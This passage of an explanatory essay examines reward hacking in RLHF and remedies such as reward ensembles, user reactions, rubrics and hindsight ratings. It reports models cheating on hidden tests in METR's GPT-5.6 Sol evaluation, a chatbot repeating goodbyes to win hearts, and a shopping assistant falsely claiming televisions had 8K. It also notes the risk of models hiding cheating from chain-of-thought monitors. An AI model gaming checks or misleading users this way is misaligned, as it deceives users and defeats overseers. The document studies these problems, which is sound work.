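Early stopping is simpler, but the developer can't tell when to stop from the proxy score, which keeps rising. Bai and colleagues describe the most rigorous check, in which people compare copies of the model saved during training. This is slow and expensive, and it misses any decline that people can't notice. A single stopping point may also suit some requests and not others, as the combination of excessive caution and undertrained helpfulness showed.

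A reward model ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Suppose three models give a boastful cover letter scores of 5, 5 and 1, and all give a plain one a 3. The average favours the boastful letter, 3.7 to 3, but a developer who uses the lowest score will choose the plain one. Using the lowest score works when the models have different flaws, but if all three learned from annotators who liked boasting, all three may give the boastful letter a 5. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

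The last defence is to collect fresh labels on the model's new answers and retrain the reward model, as Anthropic did roughly every week. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short.

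Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold model in place of human annotators. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models improved, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the latest. For most versions, however, the gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original model was reliable but discarded earlier progress, while continuing from the latest model often left it unable to recover from early over-optimisation. With real annotators, fresh labels would also repeat any preference the annotators share, however many rounds the developer ran.

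### When a program checks the answer

The programs that compute verifiable rewards, such as sets of tests for code, are still proxies, even though they don't give higher scores for a friendly tone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests don't cover. In reinforcement learning, that code gets the same reward as a correct solution.

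The reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose that out of 100 programs, 50 are correct and pass the tests, and 5 wrong ones also pass, so 55 are rewarded. If further training leaves 45 correct programs and 30 wrong ones that pass, the number rewarded rises to 75.

In most training runs, nobody knows the true reward for each answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose rules a program can check exactly. The researchers built seven faulty checkers, each with one part of the checking process corrupted, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each while the exact checker scored every answer. In every repetition with one overly lenient checker, the model earned a lower true reward than a model trained on exact scores. The loss was statistically significant in most repetitions, and another lenient checker caused a larger loss. Unlike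 a gold reward model, the exact checker can't share the proxy's flaws. But the task was easy and had explicit rules, so the size of the loss may differ for ordinary programming.

Frontier models also exploit tests when they have the chance. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured this with programming tasks altered so that a model could pass only by cheating. The models frequently did so, and stronger models generally cheated more. Because no task could be passed honestly, the results don't show how often models cheat on tasks they could solve properly.

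An agent can pass a benchmark task it should have failed without cheating. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to write seven tests and add them to an existing file. It wrote all seven but put them in a new file, and the benchmark gave it credit anyway because the checker didn't enforce the requirement. The paper reports no sign that the agent was exploiting the checker. That matters for judging the agent's conduct, but if a developer trained on this result, the reward would still reinforce ignoring the requested file.

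### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

Cheating can make it hard to tell what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

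METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
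| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate Sol, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting the attempts as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models.

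This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training on automatic checks caused the cheating. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But a developer who used the same tests as a reward and didn't detect the cheating would have reinforced it.

Penalising visible signs of cheating creates another proxy. If a developer penalised any mention of cheating in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, the model could avoid the penalty by working honestly or by cheating without mentioning it. METR approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against Sol's chain of thought, and found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. METR would be more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

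## Can training data be brought closer to what users want?

Adding a KL penalty or stopping training earlier limits how far training exploits a proxy, but doesn't make the proxy more accurate. Developers have also tried to build better proxies by collecting different data or by having answers judged at a different time. Each of these changes fixes one step between what users need and what the model learns, but adds a new measurement that training can exploit.

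### Heart reactions at Meta

If annotators are poor substitutes for users, a developer can have users judge the responses instead. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* with Meta AI, a chatbot that lets people react to a message with a heart.

They chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and return.

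Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. They then trained Llama 3 70B on this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

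| Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is reliable but small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. For the lower weight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%.

The goodbyes were a form of gaming. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The model trained with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Answer length barely changed, because the researchers knew about the bias toward long replies and had checked in advance that the reward model did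 not have it.

The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Filtering the training data hardly helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that a model couldn't make up for a useless answer with a friendly farewell.

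### Who leaves feedback, and who doesn't

Users gave hearts disproportionately often in some kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Training on the hearts increased reactions most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who asks for a tax deadline and leaves without reacting has little influence on a reward based on hearts.

Ratings are scarce in professional settings too. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) studied a language model built into a medical centre's health records, where only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback. The researchers warn that these users may differ from the rest in ways the study's data cannot show.

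Uneven response rates can badly distort an estimate of quality. If a share $s$ of answers is good, and users rate good answers at rate $r_g$ and bad ones at rate $r_b$, the share of ratings that are positive is

$$\frac{s\,r_g}{s\,r_g+(1-s)\,r_b}$$

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system where user ratings suggested that 34% of answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. By the formula, this gap would arise if users were about 9.5 times as likely to rate an answer when it was bad as when it was good. Meta's hearts have the opposite bias, since they record only approval.

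A standard correction, post-stratification, divides interactions into groups, estimates quality in each and weights the results by the groups' true sizes. This helps if programmers leave more ratings than people asking for recipes, but not if annoyed people in both groups are more likely to respond.

Developers can also use behaviour that doesn't require users to rate anything, such as reading time, rephrased requests and abandoned chats. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) found that such behaviour improved predictions of people's satisfaction with AI-written search summaries over those based on the summary's text alone. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), researchers tested a newly trained answer model in the search function of RedNote, a Chinese social platform, with 10% of live traffic in each experimental group. Engagement rose significantly,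 and the researchers concluded that people had less need to rephrase their searches.

Rephrased requests are evidence from real users, but their absence is ambiguous. Someone who stops after one answer may have what they need, may have given up, or may have believed something false, so training a model to reduce rephrased requests rewards all three outcomes.

### Learning from the next message

A user who writes "shorter, and mention my scheduling experience" tells the developer what was wrong with an answer, unlike one who only clicks a heart or a thumbs-down. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such messages as training data. They used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in the public WildChat logs.

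| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Users gave feedback far more often in words than in ratings. The method that used this feedback most directly had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer to address the user's complaint. The rewrite became the preferred answer in a training pair, and the original became the rejected one. The researchers added a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs with DPO.

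Ten people compared the resulting model with the original Llama model on 50 turns each, and preferred the new one 72.6% of the time. In a larger test, a language model compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The original Llama model's answers won 32.5% of the time and the new model's won 52.0%. Answers from a version trained on rewrites made without the user's complaint won 46.3%. About 6 of the 19.5 points gained therefore came from users' complaints, and the rest came from extra training on better answers to real prompts.

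The complaints also didn't quite match the answers in the dataset. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so they replaced its answers with new ones from Llama and kept the users' messages. A user who had asked ChatGPT for more detail could therefore appear to be complaining about a Llama answer that was already detailed. A company training on its own logs would not have this problem.

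Real user feedback needed heavy filtering because some of it was harmful, inconsistent or attached to a poor prompt. Without filtering, the method gained only 2.5 points in the judge's test. The researchers used a general reward model to help remove weak pairs, so the data again depends partly on the older proxy that user feedback was meant to replace. Feedback from a user with an unusual but sensible request may be discarded if the reward model gives the rewrite a low score.

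Other projects turn users' follow-up messages into scores. *WildReward* (2026) uses a scale on which "Okay, next question" is neutral and "That's helpful — can we apply it to drones?" is positive. When the message is unclear, the instructions let the judge rate the answer good or bad by its own assessment, which then looks like user feedback in the dataset.

The purpose of a conversation also matters. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) contrasts WildChat, where people got free access in return for sharing their logs, with Chatbot Arena, where people came to test models. The Arena conversations were shorter and had more edge cases and poorly defined tasks. An Arena user who objects to an answer may be testing whether the model gives in.

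Different signals can also suggest opposite tastes. Meta's hearts favoured a cheerful tone, while the model that summarised 5,000 WildChat users' tastes classified 84.5% as wanting serious, formal answers and 4.9% as wanting casual ones. The two products probably attracted different people and requests. A developer who trained a general assistant on either signal alone would give it the wrong tone for many users.

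Collecting conversations intrudes on users' privacy more than collecting reactions does. To learn from the nurse's follow-up, the developer has to keep her letter and her complaint about it, and to summarize her tastes, it needs her earlier chats too. Removing her name may not hide where she works or that she is looking for another job.

### How a written rule becomes a training score

Developers can also write down what a good answer should do. This brings annotators' judgements closer to the developer's intentions, since everyone can work from the same text. A constitution is a list of principles for a model to follow, and a behaviour specification describes in more detail how it should act and which instructions take priority. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are public examples. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators apply the labels, but project managers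 or clients often choose the values behind them, and end users have little control. Publishing these documents lets users see those choices and object to them, but doesn't give users the power to decide them.

Developers can use comparisons to build a principle into training data. In Constitutional AI, a language model receives a principle and two answers and picks the answer that follows the principle better. Its choices become the preference data for training an ordinary reward model.

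A rubric divides the judgement into smaller parts. If an LLM judge marks each criterion as met ($c_k=1$) or not met ($c_k=0$), and criterion $k$ is worth $w_k$ points, the score is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a developer wants honest feedback on cover letters and gives 4 points for naming the draft's main weakness, 3 for suggesting a specific change, 2 for inventing no qualifications and 1 for politeness. A reply that praises a nurse's draft and fixes two commas misses the main weakness but earns the other 6 of the 10 points, so it scores 0.6. A reply that politely tells her to lead with the ward schedule, and explains why, scores 1.

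But the same rubric can give honest replies low scores. If another applicant's letter is ready to send, a reply telling him so scores only 0.3, while one that invents a weakness and suggests a change to fix it could score 1. The criteria suited the drafts their writer had in mind, but training applies them to every draft. Writing a new rubric for each request reduces this problem, but a language model then usually writes the rubrics. In Meta's experiment with supportive values, a model-written rubric included an instruction to the judge to avoid contentious corrections.

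The judge's interpretation of the rubric is another proxy for what users want. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a language model used the same rubric to score feedback written by teaching assistants and by a language model. The model scored the assistants' feedback lower than the human raters did, and the model-written feedback higher. It underrated the assistants particularly on guidance and on acknowledging what a student had done. The experiment tested only evaluation, but training a new model with such a judge would push that model towards the judge's own way of writing.

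### How many requests can a program check?

A verifiable reward removes the approximation and estimation errors of a learned reward model, although models can exploit incomplete tests. Verifiable rewards also apply to only a small part of everyday use. Coding help made up 4.6% of ChatGPT messages in September 2026, and problems with a single numerical answer would add a little. Another 20.2% were requests for information. If developers could check all of these against a reliable reference, the total would be about a quarter, but many have no short, stable answer. A reasonable estimate is therefore that verifiable rewards could cover between 5% and 25% of ChatGPT messages. The share is probably higher for Claude's chat product and Cowork, and much higher for programming agents.

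Feedback based on verified information can also help. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the faulty steps. Simulated users pointed out the mistake without giving the correction, and the model rewrote the solution. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, and the gains extended to science questions. The feedback was unusually reliable, though, because the simulated users could always locate the error, which a student who needs help often can't do.

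### Rating advice after its consequences

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will work, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to address this problem by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

Let $U(s,a)$ be the value to the user of action $a$ when the facts are $s$. In slightly simplified notation, an immediate rating of answer $y$ and a rating in hindsight measure

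$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid y)}[U(s,a)],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,a)]$$

Here $b(\cdot\mid y)$ is what the user believes after reading the answer, and $P$ is a simulator that is not given the answer. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of supporting 8K resolution, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot persuades the user that the chance is 90%, her expected value from buying is 0.8 at that moment, but the average value in hindsight is −0.6. More persuasion can raise the value she expects, but not the value in hindsight. Even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead her, because the chatbot's answer doesn't change the simulated facts.

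The researchers tested the method mainly on a shopping assistant that could see the price and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and supplied all the training feedback. As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while customers' actual results got worse. The assistant told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

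The researchers then recruited 200 people to use assistants trained in each way. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for an unsuitable product, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable one, depending on its price.

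| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. Of all the remedies, this one has the clearest evidence that a different training signal can leave people better off, although the study's participants chose from scripted questions and didn't spend their own money. Some of the honesty also carried over to a hallucination benchmark unrelated to shopping, where the model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on hindsight feedback but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

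This experiment's outcome was easy to determine, because a table listed whether each television had the feature. Simulating the nurse's job application would require guessing what the clinic wants and who else applied. If the simulator wrongly assumes that clinics like long letters, training will favour advice to write long letters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations. A developer could instead ask the nurse a month later what happened, but would have to wait for the answer, store her contact details and separate the effect of the advice from luck.

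### Auditing and reweighting a dataset

Some mismatches come from the mix of examples, which a developer can change without collecting new judgements. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to label examples by task and quality in two large open instruction datasets, the Tülu 3 dataset and SmolTalk.

| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 23% |
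| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | About 10% | About 30% |
| Conversations with several turns | 5% | 70% |

Neither mix resembles ordinary chatbot use. The weights that correct a score for the wrong mix of tasks can also correct a training set. Coding makes up 15% of Tülu 3 but 4.6% of ChatGPT use, so matching ChatGPT would give each coding example a weight of 4.6/15, or about 0.31. The best training mix may still differ from the mix of requests, because a hard task can need more examples than an easy one that people ask for ten times as often.

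Djuhera and colleagues aimed to raise benchmark scores rather than match real use. They sampled about 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept only the best. Filtering for quality also changed the mix of tasks, cutting information-seeking prompts to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. Coding scores fell on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the new mix. The researchers then added back about 3,000 examples from the depleted categories, partly to restore instruction-following. The Llama model improved at mathematics and coding, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell from 64.4% to 63.9%. On a smaller model, the IFEval score rose by about three points.

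Their recipe kept 808,000 examples from the full datasets, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. The Llama model trained on them averaged 51.6% across 14 benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for Tülu 3 and 51.4% for SmolTalk. The reduction in data is useful, but no users tested the models, and the gain over SmolTalk is too small to notice in conversation.

An audit by topic can also miss a problem that depends on whether the user is right. Suppose the more agreeable answer wins 60% of 10,000 comparisons about relationships. That could be harmless if users are usually right. But labeling each comparison by whether the user's claim is right might show that the agreeable answer wins 62% of the 8,000 comparisons where the user is right and 52% of the 2,000 where the user is wrong. Giving those 2,000 comparisons more weight would make the problem worse, because just over half of them reward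 the wrong answer. The developer would have to remove them or have better-informed people judge them again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide labels for valid and invalid claims that make such an audit possible, but they did not train a model on data corrected this way.

Developers can also select examples that resemble an intended use. For a clinic's chatbot, they could collect a few hundred real requests, convert these and the training prompts into vectors that represent their meaning, and keep the training prompts closest to the requests. This matches subject and wording but does not check whether the answers are right. The selected data can also reflect the habits of the few people who supplied the requests. When Jin and colleagues compared datasets of the same size, training on conversations from 1,268 users worked better than training on those from ten.

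### LLM judges, simulated users and real votes

All these methods need many judgements. Language models can supply them cheaply and make up for a shortage of people's time, if their judgements resemble people's. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared models' judgements with votes on the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit.

The researchers collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions and ranked each answer against others to the same question, which removed differences in how much traffic each question got. They then took one answer from each of four levels of popularity and asked four language models to rank them. The models identified the most popular answer between 8% and 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

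The researchers also asked language models to write answers for each level of popularity. When asked for more popular answers, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. On the real sites, popular answers had more emotional appeal and more memorable wording, while answers with explicit reasoning got slightly fewer votes. A formula predicted the intended popularity of the models' answers almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at predicting the actual popularity of people's answers.

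In another part of the study, 100 annotators compared ordinary AI answers with real ones. They preferred the AI answer 60.4% of the time, although they usually recognised the real answer as more human. This suggests that people don't dislike the models' style, and that votes and direct comparisons measured different things. People vote while browsing, and an early answer or a famous author may attract votes regardless of quality. Most voters also weren't the people who asked the question. A developer who used votes instead of comparisons would get livelier answers, but not necessarily more useful ones.

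Zhang and colleagues had a model find and rewrite passages that explained too much, which closed 54.4% of the measured gap on average across four model families. Annotators preferred the rewritten answers to real ones 67.4% of the time, but the confidence interval overlaps with the one for unrevised answers. The method edits answers after the model writes them, so it doesn't show what training on such data would do.

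Simulated users are similarly weak at predicting individual actions. *AlignUSER* (2026) tested how well language models could predict what people would do next on recommendation sites. GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time, Claude 3.7 10.8% and Llama 3.3 8.3%. Removing the description of the person made almost no difference, which fits PRISM-X's finding that simulated participants were poor at predicting individuals' choices. A simulator trained for the task reached 51.5%, but it had to be trained on how real people behave, so it doesn't remove the need to observe them.

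### Comparing the remedies

The remedies work on different links, so a developer can combine them, and some depend on one another. Meta needed a helpfulness reward from annotators to keep hearts from dominating, and Jin and colleagues needed a reward model to filter complaints. The table compares the remedies using evidence from these trials.

| Remedy | Link repaired | Evidence with real users | New failure | Cost and privacy |
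|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions and behaviour | Annotators judge in place of users | Large live tests at Meta and RedNote | Goodbyes, forced cheerfulness, ambiguous silence | Cheap; uses private activity |
| Follow-up messages | Ratings don't give reasons | Real messages; ten people judged the results | Noisy complaints; filters that reject unusual tastes | Cheap; needs full conversations |
| Written rules and rubrics | Annotators interpret vague aims differently | People and an LLM judge scored the same feedback differently | Criteria that don't fit the request; the judge's own taste | Cheap once written; little personal data |
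| Checkable rewards | Reward models make errors | Mostly benchmarks | Passing the check without meeting the need | Good tests take work; little personal data |
| Hindsight ratings | Users misjudge what will help them | 200 people in a scripted shopping task | Advice that suits a mistaken simulator | Simulation is cheap; real follow-up is slow and intrusive |
| Auditing and selection | The dataset has the wrong mix | None; benchmarks only | Tuning the mix to benchmarks | One labelling pass; a realistic target needs usage logs |
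| LLM judges and simulated users | People's time is scarce | Weak match with votes and clicks | Too much explicit reasoning; too little variety | Cheapest; needs real behaviour to check against |
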